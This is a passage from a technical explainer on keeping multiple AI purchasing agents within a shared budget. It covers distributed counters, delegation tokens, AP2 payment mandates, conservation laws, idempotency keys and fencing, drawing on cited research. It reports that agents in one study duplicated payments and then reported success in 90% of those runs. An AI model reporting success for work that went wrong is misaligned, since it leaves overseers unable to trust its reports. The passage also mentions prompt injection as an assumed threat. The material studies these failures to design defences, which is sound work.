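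Uber uses the random-drop formula but collects data differently. Local proxies report their traffic, controllers add it up and compute the share to drop, and the proxies apply that share for each caller. The system handles about 80 million requests a second, and its response can lag behind actual traffic by two to three seconds.

Flow proportional share would not transfer directly to purchasing agents. It estimates demand from the behavior of TCP, the standard internet protocol that slows down when packets go missing. An agent that retries every refused order sends more requests when it is refused, so refusals would raise the measured demand. Raghavan and colleagues warn that if all N limiters lost contact, the total could reach N times the limit. As a fallback, they propose lowering the limit by 1/N for each lost peer, so a fully disconnected system ends up with equal fixed shares.

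### How often agents need to report

More frequent reports give a more accurate total but require more messages. The slides *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012) call the basic version the countdown problem, where the goal is to raise an alert when several observers have together counted τ events, for example when a chain of stores gets its millionth customer. Reporting every event takes τ messages. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, by Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, gives a method that needs far fewer.

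Suppose k agents have R units of budget left, and a coordinator wants to know when they have used it.

1. Each agent reports every time it has used another R/(2k) units.
2. After k reports in total, whichever agents sent them, the coordinator asks every agent for its exact count.
3. The coordinator subtracts the total from R and starts a new round with smaller steps.

Suppose ten agents that make $1 calls share a remaining budget of $1,000. The step is $1,000/20 = $50, so each agent reports after every $50 it spends. When the tenth report arrives, the agents have reported 10 × $50 = $500. The agent that sent the last report has nothing unreported, and the other nine have less than $50 each, so total spending is between $500 and $950. This works even if one agent does all the spending and sends all ten reports.

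Each round uses up at least half of the remaining budget, because k × R/(2k) = R/2. After six rounds at most 1,000/2⁶, or about $15, is left, and the agents can then report every dollar. A round takes k reports, k requests for a count, k answers and k notices of the new step, or 4k messages. The whole countdown thus needs at most 6 × 40 + 15 = 255 messages instead of 1,000. In general,

messages ≤ 4k × ⌈log₂(R/2k)⌉ + 2k,

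where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A budget of a million units takes the same ten agents at most 660 messages. Cormode and colleagues show that the coordinator can even skip the exact recount and just announce that the step has halved, which leaves about 2k messages per round.

A coordinator that needs less precision can stop after fewer rounds. If it may raise the alarm once a fraction ε of the budget is left, about log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough, so a margin of 10% takes four rounds. Cormode and colleagues proved that no method without randomness can do much better. In a randomized method, each agent sends a signal only occasionally, by chance, and the coordinator estimates the total from the signals. The number of messages then grows with 1/ε² and need not grow with the number of agents, but the alarm has a small probability of being wrong.

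### From an alarm to a hard limit

The countdown detects a threshold if messages arrive immediately and agents spend in small units, but neither condition holds for the office. Suppose the coordinator has received nine reports totaling $450, and each of the ten agents has spent another $49 that it hasn't reported. Together they have spent $940. If one agent then buys a $300 desk, the total reaches $1,240 before the tenth report goes out. Late reports cause similar overspending, as with the lagging meters earlier, and so do lost reports.

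To turn the alarm into a hard limit, the coordinator has to hand out budget before agents spend it, as the ledger does with reservations. Each agent gets a small grant and must stop when it has used it up, until it receives another. A large order needs a grant that covers its price. Slow or lost messages then only make agents wait, but unused grants strand some of the money. With ten agents and $1,000:

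| Size of each grant | Messages to hand out the full $1,000 | Most that nine idle agents can hold when the tenth is refused |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2,000 | $9 |
| $10 | 200 | $90 |
| $50 | 40 | $450 |
| $100 | 20 | $900 |

Grants of $100 amount to equal fixed shares, and grants of $1 to asking the ledger about every call.

Whether this strictness is worth the delay depends on what an overshoot does. A server that receives 5% too many requests for two seconds usually just slows down or rejects some of them. Jiang and colleagues accepted their delay because the alternative was to drop valid traffic while the system still had room. The shared counter that Kosorin and colleagues built fails open, which is reasonable when the provider enforces its own limit anyway. Even then, an overshoot does some harm, because major providers count rejected requests against the limit.

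An irreversible payment has no such second safeguard, and spending less next week does not recover the money. The company can use both kinds of limit for the same agents. An approximate limit of ten orders an hour would slow an agent stuck in a loop, and an eleventh order would do little harm if the ledger still had to approve its price.

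## Handing budget from one agent to another

In many workflows, an agent creates helpers and gives them part of its allowance, so the company does not decide how much each agent may spend. The agent usually passes on permissions too, such as the right to order from approved suppliers, but copying a permission has different effects from copying an allowance.

If the furniture agent may order from three suppliers and gives two helpers the same permission, the company still deals with only three suppliers. But suppose the furniture agent has $100 left and gives a lamp agent and a chair agent each a token, a signed digital document, that allows purchases "up to $100". Each can spend $100 without exceeding its token's limit, and together they will have spent $200.

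Zhu and Wang draw the same distinction, noting that two children can hold the same narrow permission even when only one of them may spend the last dollar. If a parent has b dollars and gives bᵢ to child i, a permission rule only requires bᵢ ≤ b for each child, while a budget rule requires b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ b. Under the permission rule alone, if every agent creates five helpers and passes its own "$100" token to each unchanged, three levels of delegation produce 125 agents at the bottom, which can together spend $12,500.

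### What delegation tokens guarantee

An attenuating authorization token lets its holder make a weaker token for another agent without contacting the original issuer. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the new token can't add tools or tool arguments, allow more levels of further delegation, or last longer than the token it was made from. The signatures form a chain, so a seller can check that no holder passed on more permissions than it had.

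The seller can't use that chain to check the total. The chair agent's chain runs from the company to the furniture agent to the chair agent, and every link is valid. The lamp agent's token belongs to another chain, which the seller has no reason to receive. The chair agent's token looks the same whether or not the lamp agent has already spent the $100.

AIP, an identity protocol for agents, adds verifiable identities and records of who delegated what and which work is complete. Its tokens can also carry a dollar ceiling, which agents can lower but not raise when they pass it on. According to Zhu and Wang, this ceiling applies to each token and is not a running balance. The software that runs the agents still has to add up the spending. Otherwise, even one agent with one token could place several $100 orders.

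Such tokens are still useful alongside a budget. Each purchase has to be charged to the right balance in the ledger, and a chain of identities can establish that the lamp agent acts for the company. Narrow permissions also restrict what a manipulated agent can buy. In Zhu and Wang's own scheme, a child agent therefore receives both an amount no larger than its parent's and a permission no broader.

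A token can be safe to copy if it only refers to a balance stored elsewhere. The names of shared budgets in Docker's agent software work this way.

### Payment mandates and the running balance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that lets an agent prove to sellers and payment companies that its user authorized a purchase. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google created AP2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, which announced the donation in April 2026.

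Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an open payment mandate, which lists conditions on future payments. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one payment and presents both mandates together. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, must check the payment against the conditions, as must the payment network if it takes part.

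One possible condition is an amount range, which applies to each payment separately. Another is a budget, which caps the total over repeated uses of the same mandate. The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* happens to be a budget of $1,000. A verifier may approve a payment of x dollars only if

x + all earlier payments under this mandate ≤ 1,000,

and must then add x to the total.

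This is the same check that a central ledger makes, but AP2 doesn't name a single party to keep the running balance. It only requires whoever evaluates the condition to track the total. If an agent can present the mandate to two wallets and each counts only the payments it approved, each wallet can approve $1,000. Checking the total and adding the payment to it also have to be one atomic step, or two simultaneous payments can both pass the check before either is counted.

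AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which outside text manipulates a model, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Yet its main rule against double spending applies to the shopping agent, which must not approve a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 suggests enforcing this with ordinary program code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. Wallets, networks and payment processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping payments. Read literally, the rule against double spending would also forbid the repeated payments for which the budget condition exists.

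The five purchasing agents don't fit easily into this scheme, because an open mandate contains the public key of the agent that may use it, and AP2 version 0.2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. Giving each agent its own $1,000 mandate would let the five spend $5,000 in total, and giving each a $200 mandate would fix their shares. To let the agents share the whole $1,000, the company could have one program sign every payment under a single mandate, and that program would need to keep the ledger.

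Farigate, which makes a gate for checking agents' payments, records the budget condition as evidence but lists its enforcement as future work. AP2 provides an error for verifiers that can't evaluate a condition, and the user can then be asked to approve the purchase directly.

### The conservation law for a tree

Without a shared balance, agents have to limit the budgets they hand on. According to Zhu and Wang's summary, *Agent Contracts*, by Ye and Tan, requires that the budgets of an agent's children add up to no more than the agent's own budget. The agent's own spending has to count toward that limit too. Otherwise, a furniture agent with $400 could give all of it to helpers and then buy a $50 rug.

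Let Bₐ be the budget of agent a and cₐ the amount it spends itself. The full rule is

cₐ + Σ Bₖ ≤ Bₐ,

where the sum runs over the agent's children k. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, use the rule in this form.

If every agent obeys it, then an agent and all its descendants together spend at most that agent's budget. Let Tₐ be their total spending. The proof is by induction, starting with the agents at the bottom of the tree:

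1. An agent without children has Tₐ = cₐ, and the rule gives cₐ ≤ Bₐ.
2. For an agent with children, suppose the claim already holds for each child, so Tₖ ≤ Bₖ. Then Tₐ = cₐ + Σ Tₖ ≤ cₐ + Σ Bₖ ≤ Bₐ.

Repeating the second step up to the root gives a total of at most $1,000 for the whole office.

Suppose the furniture agent has $400, buys a chair for $150, and gives $180 to a desk agent and $70 to a lamp agent. Together, the three can spend at most $400, including the chair. The desk agent can divide its $180 among further helpers without asking anyone, because the same rule applies to those helpers.

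Ye and Tan also let child agents return unspent budget. If the lamp agent finishes after spending $45, its budget has to drop to $45 before the furniture agent can reuse the other $25. Zhu and Wang point out that checking the allocations at one moment doesn't show whether a former child agent can still spend money it has returned.

Ye and Tan tested their system on 50 topics with a pipeline of three agents, and Zhu and Wang report that the test produced no violations of the conservation law. This evidence is modest because the test did not cover crashes or lost messages. Ye and Tan also acknowledge that one call can exceed the budget before its usage is known, since their monitor checks only between actions. The inequality cₐ ≤ Bₐ in the proof can therefore fail for the agent making the call.

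When many agents run at once, each can start one such call, so 125 agents making $2 calls could exceed the limit by almost $250. Docker checks its budgets between turns and warns that a run can exceed its limit by whatever the turn in progress uses.

Talluri and colleagues apply the rule to six quantities at once. Their example has a coordinator and three helpers:

| | Loop iterations | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
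|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Coder | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Tester | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Left for the coordinator | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The allocation satisfies the rule in every column, but the coordinator can't use its 340,000 tokens because it has no iterations or calls left for its own work. A surplus of one resource doesn't make up for a lack of another. Zhu and Wang likewise forbid exchanging one resource for another unless the principal has authorized a conversion.

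Talluri and colleagues check the planned allocations before the first model call and reject any plan that hands out too much. The check takes time proportional to the number of agents and links. Their theorem holds only if a program keeps each agent within its budget while it runs and every tool call has a fixed cost. With variable costs, they can bound only the expected spending.

### Budgets that a program cannot copy

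The conservation law also fails if the furniture agent gives the same $180 to two helpers. This mistake is easy to make in most programming languages, because a budget is just a number and a program can copy numbers freely.

An affine type prevents the copying. A program can use a value of such a type at most once, and passing the value to another part of the program moves it there. The old name for it then stops working. Rust's compiler enforces this, and Khan's Token Budgets library uses it for agents' budgets. In simplified notation:

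```
let (desk, lamp) = furniture.split(180, 70);
start(desk_agent, desk);
start(lamp_agent, desk);   // error: desk has already moved
```

The compiler rejects the third line, so the program can't run until someone corrects that line. In the earlier experiment with three child agents, this check ruled out the race that let the unguarded counter overspend.

Linear types are stricter and require a program to use each value exactly once. Khan chose affine types because discarding a budget unused leaves money unspent but can't push spending over the limit.

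The compiler's guarantee covers who can use a budget, not whether the amounts are right:

| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Nobody copies a budget | Compiler |
| Nobody spends a budget after handing it over or splitting it | Compiler |
| Only approved code creates a new budget | Compiler and the operator's list of approved code |
| The next call fits within the remaining budget | Subtraction at run time |
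| The estimate for a call is at least its actual cost | Tests of the estimates for each provider and model |
| The reported charge is the true charge | The provider |

The third row matters because a program that could create new $1,000 budgets at will could overspend without copying one. Khan wrote nine small programs that break the compiler's rules in different ways, and the compiler rejected all nine. The guarantee applies to source code that avoids Rust's "unsafe" features. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program always stays within the spending cap.

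In a comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cap chosen to expose differences, Khan found that the Rust library, a plain Python counter and Agent Contracts did equally well. As in the earlier experiment, the compiler helps only when a program is incorrect. Few teams can use it for now because none of the 21 frameworks in Khan's catalog is written in Rust.

The compiler's protection ends when a program sends $40 to an agent on another computer, because the program has to write the amount into a message, which anyone can copy. Zhu and Wang give every transfer an identifier and name the receiver in a signed certificate. The receiver records the identifier when it accepts the money, so a second copy of the certificate adds nothing to its budget.

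### A negative allowance

An error in a real Python library shows how a budget can grow even when nobody copies it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes the library, which controls which tools an agent can use at each stage of a task and also gives agents budgets. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so that they can't both spend it.

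Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. Suppose a parent with $1,000 gives a child −$200. The parent then has

1,000 − (−200) = $1,200.

The child can't spend anything, but the parent can now exceed the original limit by $200. The two balances still add up to $1,000, so a test that checked only their sum would have passed.

The induction fails at its first step because the child has a budget of −$200, so it exceeds its budget even when it spends nothing. The conservation law therefore requires every allocation to be zero or more. The definitions in Talluri et al. and in Zhu and Wang ensure this by allowing only whole numbers from zero upward.

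Affine types alone would not have prevented the error. The program could split the budget once, use each part at most once, and still leave the parent with an extra $200. Ordinary type checking doesn't help either if −200 and 200 have the same type. The split operation has to reject the negative amount.

Sikaroudi fixed the error in version 0.0.4, which requires amounts to be finite and non-negative. Amounts must be finite because software can also represent infinity and "not a number", a special value that makes every less-than or greater-than comparison false. A check that refuses a payment only when it exceeds the balance would accept that value. Concordat also forbids a parent with a limited budget from creating a child with an unlimited one. Version 0.0.4 fixed a second fault, in which the programs that run the agents kept going after the dollar budget ran out.

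Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents got a customer's confirmation before changing a booking. They didn't measure how well the budgets work. The library doesn't yet use static types to check the budgets.

### Joining branches that share an ancestor

The proof for a tree assumes that every agent has one parent, but branches of a workflow often merge. Suppose the desk agent and the lamp agent each choose an item, and a delivery agent takes both results and books one van. The two branches share a pot with $100 left, and each passes on its result with the note "$100 available". Both notes are correct, but they refer to the same $100. A delivery agent that adds them together will count $200 and might book a van for $160.

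Adding the two amounts would have been right if the desk agent had owned $60, the lamp agent had owned a separate $40, and both had transferred their money. A balance alone doesn't show which case applies, because it doesn't identify which dollars it counts.

Zhu and Wang solve this by treating a budget as a set of individual units, as if each of the $1,000 had a serial number. Splitting a budget divides the set, and each unit goes to one owner. If X and Y are the sets that two branches bring to a join, then

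|X| + |Y| = |X ∪ Y| + |X ∩ Y|,

where |X| is the number of units in X, X ∪ Y contains the units in either set, and X ∩ Y contains those in both. The sum of the balances is correct only if the sets have no unit in common:

| Desk branch | Lamp branch | Sum of balances | Distinct dollars | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars 1–100 | Dollars 1–100 | $200 | $100 | Refuse |
| Dollars 1–60 | Dollars 41–100 | $120 | $100 | Refuse |
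| Dollars 1–60 | Dollars 61–100 | $100 | $100 | Allow |

Zhu and Wang reject any join in which the sets of dollars overlap, a rule they call lineage disjointness. Counting the shared dollars once isn't enough, because an overlap means that at least one branch has a claim to money it doesn't exclusively own, and another agent may be about to spend it. A practical system can store ranges of units instead of listing each one, with a record of where each range came from.

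The join also has to remove the money from both branches in the same atomic step that creates the combined budget. If the desk agent kept its $60 for even a moment afterward, it could spend money that the delivery agent already had. Both branches must come from the same original grant, and the join must use the current version of each.

An agent may spend a combined budget only on purchases that both contributing branches were permitted to make. If the desk branch may pay only furniture sellers and transport firms, and the lamp branch may pay only lighting sellers and transport firms, the delivery agent may spend the combined $100 only on transport. When two branches have no permitted purchases in common, it makes more sense to keep their budgets separate.

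Receiving another agent's results does not give an agent any budget. Zhu and Wang therefore keep two graphs, one that tracks which tasks depend on which and one that tracks where the budget came from. A reviewer can depend on ten branches without owning any budget.

Counting units also gives a proof that works even when branches rejoin and no longer form a tree. The grant contains 1,000 units, each unit has one owner at a time, and a spent unit never becomes available again. Splits, transfers and joins change the owners but create no units. As long as every charge uses up units of at least the same value, the agents can't spend more than $1,000.

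## Actions whose outcome is unknown

Counting units proves that the agents stay within $1,000 only if a spent unit never becomes available again. A ledger breaks this condition if it gives back money reserved for a payment that later goes through. Zhu and Wang begin with a failure of this kind, in which a budget for two payments ends up funding three. If each payment is worth $500, their example fits the office:

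1. The company gives $500 to the furniture agent and $500 to the screen agent.
2. The screen agent spends its $500.
3. The furniture agent reserves its $500 and sends a payment for a desk. No reply arrives.
4. After a while the controller, the program that manages the agents' shares, declares the furniture agent dead and takes back its $500.
5. The screen agent receives that $500 and spends it.
6. The payment for the desk goes through after all.

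The company has now paid $1,500. The shares never added up to more than $1,000, and each agent paid only with money the controller had given it. The mistake was in step 4, where the controller released the $500 without evidence that the payment had failed.

### Why a longer timeout does not help

When the controller stops waiting for a reply, the payment request may have been lost on its way to the seller, it may still be in a queue, or the seller may have charged the company and sent a confirmation that was lost. Releasing the reserved money is safe only in the first case. The controller has received no reply in any of these cases, so any rule based on elapsed time treats them all the same way.

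Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, proves a version of this for retries. Suppose a recovery program always completes the order within time T when a request gets lost, which requires sending a second request by then. Now suppose the first request is only slow and takes effect after more than T + λ, where λ is the delay before a new order appears in the seller's records. Up to time T, the program gets the same answers in both situations, even if it searches those records, so it sends the second request in both. The slow request then takes effect too, and the company pays twice. The same argument applies if the program releases the money instead of sending a second request. It has the same form as the argument about one dollar and two groups of agents in a partition.

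Waiting does work if the seller guarantees that no request takes longer than a known time Δ. The program can then wait for Δ + λ and check the records once. Li points out that few services document such a bound. Li also tested programs that had to guess one. When slow requests always took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate, while one that waited 60 seconds completed 43%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that waited an hour completed only 84% without a duplicate.

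Better record-keeping on the company's side doesn't help either. In *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log*, Andreakis (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to study a process that crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did so. The proof constructs two situations in which the sender's records are identical, but the receiver has accepted the message in only one. Any recovery rule that reads only the sender's records will therefore duplicate the message in one situation or fail to deliver it in the other. If the receiver provides a complete and current record of what it has accepted, a recovery process can work out exactly what is missing.

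### How often agents repeat a payment

Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as charging customers and publishing announcements, and made some requests fail. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once and gave them tools to look up most of their past actions. When an action had taken effect and only the confirmation was missing, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. Agents reported success in 90% of runs where they had duplicated an action, so their reports would not have alerted the company.

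A lookup that shows out-of-date records can be worse than none. The frontier models duplicated about 30% of the actions that they could look up and that had no protection against repeats, but only 13% of those they could not look up. When they could not look up an action, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, found that agents requested the same action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs where the outcome was uncertain. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost. Li's much lower figure of 0.5% is not directly comparable, because it counts actions that happened twice rather than requests to repeat them.

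### Release money only on proof

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, agents can propose purchases but can't move budget themselves. A ledger moves it, and every payment passes through a gateway that records which orders it has accepted.

1. Reserve: the ledger sets aside the most that the order can cost.
2. Record: in the same database transaction, it saves the details of the order and the message for the seller, but does not yet allow the message to go out.
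3. Quarantine: in a second transaction, it moves the money from "reserved" to "quarantined" and signs a permit for the order.
4. Dispatch: the message goes to the gateway, which checks the permit before it accepts the order.
5. Settle: when a signed receipt arrives, the ledger moves the actual charge to "committed" and makes the rest available again. A second copy of the receipt changes nothing.
6. Recover: if no receipt arrives, the ledger asks the gateway about the order. A receipt leads to settlement, and a signed certificate that the order never took effect and never will releases the full amount. Without either, the money stays in quarantine.

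The quarantine has to come before the dispatch because the program can crash between any two steps:

| Moment of the crash | State of the money on restart | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ledger saves the reservation | Available | Nothing to do |
| After the reservation, before the quarantine | Reserved | Release the money, since the message can't have gone out |
| After the quarantine, before the dispatch | Quarantined | Ask the gateway |
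| After the seller charges, before settlement | Quarantined | Ask the gateway |

The ledger's records are identical in the last two rows, so it may hold back money for an order that was never sent. If the program sent the order before moving the money, a crash in between would leave a real payment whose money still looked safe to release. The separate "reserved" state identifies the orders that the ledger can cancel without outside confirmation.

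### Six states of budget

Every dollar is in exactly one of six states. Available money is free to spend. Money in transit has left one agent's share but has not yet reached another's. Reserved money belongs to an order that can't have gone out yet, and quarantined money to one that may have. Committed money has paid for something. Forfeited money belonged to an order whose outcome nobody could establish, and the company has given up on using it. Together,

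available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

In the opening example, the ledger would go through these states:

| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company issues the budget | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Company sends $500 to each agent | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both agents accept | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
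| Screen agent pays and gets a receipt | $500 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| Furniture agent reserves money for the desk | $0 | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| The desk order goes out | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Timeout | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Screen agent asks for another $500: refused | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| A late receipt shows a charge of $480 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $980 | $0 |

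The timeout can cause the ledger to query the gateway again, but it can't move money in the ledger. If the gateway had instead certified that the order never took effect, the full $500 would have become available, and the screen agent could have received it.

Checking the equation alone would not have revealed the original mistake. A ledger that releases the $500 after a timeout moves it from "quarantined" to "available", and the six amounts still add up to $1,000. After the screen agent spends the money again, the ledger shows $1,000 committed, but the company has paid $1,500. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second requirement. Each real payment must match exactly one order, that order's money must be quarantined, committed or forfeited, and no two payments may match the same order.

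### Idempotency keys

If the furniture agent's payment gets no reply, the simplest way to find out what happened is to send it again, provided the seller can recognize the repeat. To make this possible, the sender attaches an identifier called an idempotency key to the request. The receiver carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeats with the original result. In Li's simulation, whose billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with different details produced an error.

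If all copies of a request have the same idempotency key, at most one takes effect, so the sender can repeat the request after a timeout without knowing whether the first attempt took effect. Repeating it until an answer arrives makes sure that one copy does. A repeat doesn't need new budget because it draws on the existing reservation.

Li tested this by adding keys to every tool whose actions were unsafe to repeat. Agents used them in 98% of runs without further help, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key did. In two more cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Having a program choose the keys is therefore safer than leaving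 the choice to the model. Zhu and Wang compute each key from the budget grant, the agent's share, the order, the seller and the details of the purchase.

A key stops one order from happening twice, but it doesn't stop two orders with different keys from spending the same dollar. Andreakis proves that once the receiver deletes its record of a request, it may treat a repeat as new, so a key protects the company only while that record exists. If a seller keeps keys for 24 hours, for example, a ledger that comes back from a two-day outage can't safely resend orders it sent before the outage.

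### Fencing by epoch

Suppose the controller replaces the furniture agent, but the old agent is still running and sends an order it prepared earlier. The usual defense is to number the successive holders of a share. Zhu and Wang call this number an epoch. The old agent has epoch 1 and its replacement has epoch 2. Before the replacement may spend anything, the controller tells the gateway to reject new orders from epoch 1, which is called fencing.

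The gateway has to perform the check. If epoch 2 were recorded only in the ledger, the gateway would still accept a prepared order from the old agent.

A fence blocks new orders but doesn't cancel those that the gateway has already accepted. The gateway may have accepted the desk payment a minute before the fence went up, and the payment could still reach the seller an hour later. The replacement agent can therefore use the old agent's idle money but not the quarantined $500. Releasing the $500 requires both the fence and proof that the gateway never accepted the order. Without the fence, the order could arrive just after a check of the gateway found no record of it.

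Andreakis proves that a fence against late arrivals may reject an old request that would have completed a task that still needed doing.

### Four conditions

Zhu and Wang identify four conditions that a system must meet together to keep real payments within the budget. For each, they describe a budget of a single unit that fails if the system drops that condition and keeps the other three. With a budget of one dollar:

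| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each dollar has only one owner | Two agents reserve the same dollar under different keys, and both payments go through with valid receipts. |
| Each order causes at most one payment | The seller carries out one order twice, but the ledger contains only one order. |
| Receipts show the full charge | A purchase costs $1 and its receipt shows $0, so the ledger releases a dollar that is gone. |
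| The fence comes before any reuse | The ledger gives an old order's dollar to a new agent, then the gateway accepts the old order, and both go through. |

The table shows why a company can't get this guarantee by buying a single component. A Bounded Counter, described earlier, meets the first condition but can't detect that a seller charged twice. Idempotency keys meet the second condition but not the other three.

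### What the guarantee assumes

Zhu and Wang state nine assumptions. Some are common in database work, such as storage that survives crashes and signatures that nobody can forge. Three others are harder to meet in an office that buys from outside sellers.

The company has to trust the gateway to enforce fences, recognize repeated orders and report accurately what happened to each one. Even if the company runs its own gateway, the gateway's request to the seller can go unanswered, so the seller also has to cooperate, for example by supporting idempotency keys or a reliable way to look up orders. If a seller issues receipts but can't recognize repeats or confirm that an order never happened, the ledger can still avoid unsafe refunds, but it may have to hold some money forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger's figures will be consistent with one another but may not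 match what the company paid.

The guarantee also requires complete mediation, as does any limit that a monitor enforces. Finally, no order can be allowed to cost more than its reservation. If the seller can add a delivery charge afterward, a $500 reservation doesn't bound the cost of a $500 desk. Zhu and Wang advise either reserving the worst-case cost or no longer claiming a hard limit. The next section covers how to find that worst case.

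All of this applies to a single budget grant. If the company accidentally issues two grants of $1,000, the agents can spend $2,000 while both ledgers balance.

### Model checking and crash tests

Zhu and Wang proved their main results by hand. They also used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. Their model of payments and recovery had two units of budget, two agents and two epochs. The checker found 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. A second model, with 21 states, covered splitting and joining budgets. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the checker found the failure within a few steps.

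These checks cover less than the number of states suggests. The payment model gives every unit exactly one location by definition, so checking it could not reveal a unit with two owners. Only the proof and the much smaller second model address that fault.

The crash tests ran a ledger and a gateway as separate processes, each with its own database, and killed them at chosen moments, such as just before and just after saving a reservation. The ten scenarios included nine kills. The one without a kill tested a payment that the gateway accepted before a fence and that completed afterward. A separate checking program found no violations in any of the ten scenarios, and it did detect the error in a version that refunded after a timeout.

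The tests used no language models and no real sellers. They didn't cover transfers of budget between databases or joins, and they can't show that another company's software follows the protocol correctly. Zhu and Wang, who work for a company that develops agent-governance technology, did not publish the test code with the paper. The tests are good evidence that the protocol handles the crashes tested, but little evidence of how it would perform in a working purchasing system.

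### Two-phase commit and sagas

A payment's outcome can be uncertain because the ledger and the seller save their records separately. Two-phase commit is the standard way to make several databases save a change together. A coordinator first has each database prepare the change and guarantee that it can complete it. If they all do, the coordinator has them complete the change. Otherwise, it has them cancel it. With this method, the ledger would record the $500 if and only if the seller charged it.

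Few outside services support two-phase commit, in which each participant promises to complete an action if the coordinator decides to go ahead. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support it, and that software on the agent's side can't make up for this. Even where a seller does, some money may get stuck, because a participant that has promised must hold the funds until it learns the coordinator's decision.

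A saga, introduced in 1987, needs less cooperation. It divides a task into steps and gives each one a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a refund. If a later step fails, the program undoes the earlier ones in reverse order. In the office example, the program would let the third payment go through and then request a refund from the seller.

That doesn't keep the limit, though it may be good customer practice. The limit applies at every moment, and the company had paid $1,500 before the refund. If the seller keeps a 10% restocking fee, the refund is $450 and the final total is $1,050, which is still over. The seller may also refuse the refund altogether. Li's grading likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a compensating action is a new action that needs its own permission and budget, since canceling an order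 can cost money too.

Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensation. Mohammadi and colleagues tested several methods on a task that ended by sending an email, and made each run fail in a way that should have stopped the email. The saga still sent the email in 400 of 500 runs.

### Atomix and CapLease

In the same test, Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, sent none of the 500 emails. It sorts actions by whether a program can undo them. It sends an agent's hotel booking at once, with a cancellation ready, but holds the confirmation email until the whole task is ready to finish. The sorting has to be right, because Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails when the researchers deliberately put email in the wrong category.

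Atomix could hold the desk payment until the furniture agent's plan is final, which would help the company avoid some refunds. But the reply can still get lost after Atomix releases the payment. Atomix prevents duplicate retries only within a single process, and it doesn't divide a shared budget among agents.

CapLease, built by Xu and colleagues, is designed to stop an agent from repeating an action more times than the user approved. Suppose a user confirms one $500 transfer and the agent receives a single-use token. The transfer succeeds, but the agent never receives the reply and asks for permission again. A service that tracks only used tokens will issue a new one, and the money will be sent twice. CapLease ties the permission to the user's confirmation and stores how many times the action may happen. Each permitted use keeps the same idempotency key as it moves from "issued" to "prepared"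 to "committed", so asking again returns the existing permission.

Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the system in 12,000 test runs and found no excess uses or duplicate actions when the receiver honored the key. When the receiver ignored keys, duplicates occurred even though CapLease's records were correct. An ordinary server that stored the same records gave the same protection, so the protection comes from the stored records, not the form of the token. CapLease limits how often one approved action can happen, but the office needs to limit the total cost of many different purchases. Zhu and Wang's protocol limits total cost and also lets agents spend their own shares during a partition.

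### Budget that stays locked

Because the system never guesses the outcome of an order, some money may remain unusable indefinitely. After the desk order times out, the office has $500 committed and $500 in quarantine. The kitchen agent can't buy tea until somebody learns whether the desk order went through, which may never happen if the seller doesn't answer. Zhu and Wang guarantee that the agents will stay within the limit, but not that they will always be able to continue.

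The company can reduce the problem by placing large orders only with sellers that support keys and lookups. It can also cap how much each agent may have in quarantine at once. Otherwise, a faulty agent could lock up the whole budget by sending orders to a seller that never replies. A person can sometimes get evidence that a program can't, for instance by phoning the seller.

If all of that fails, the company can forfeit the $500. This shows the loss in the ledger but doesn't free any of the money, even if a receipt turns up later and the desk cost only $480. If the office needs its screens urgently, the company can approve another $500. It should record this as a decision to raise the limit to $1,500, because it may end up paying that much.

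## Costs that are not known in advance

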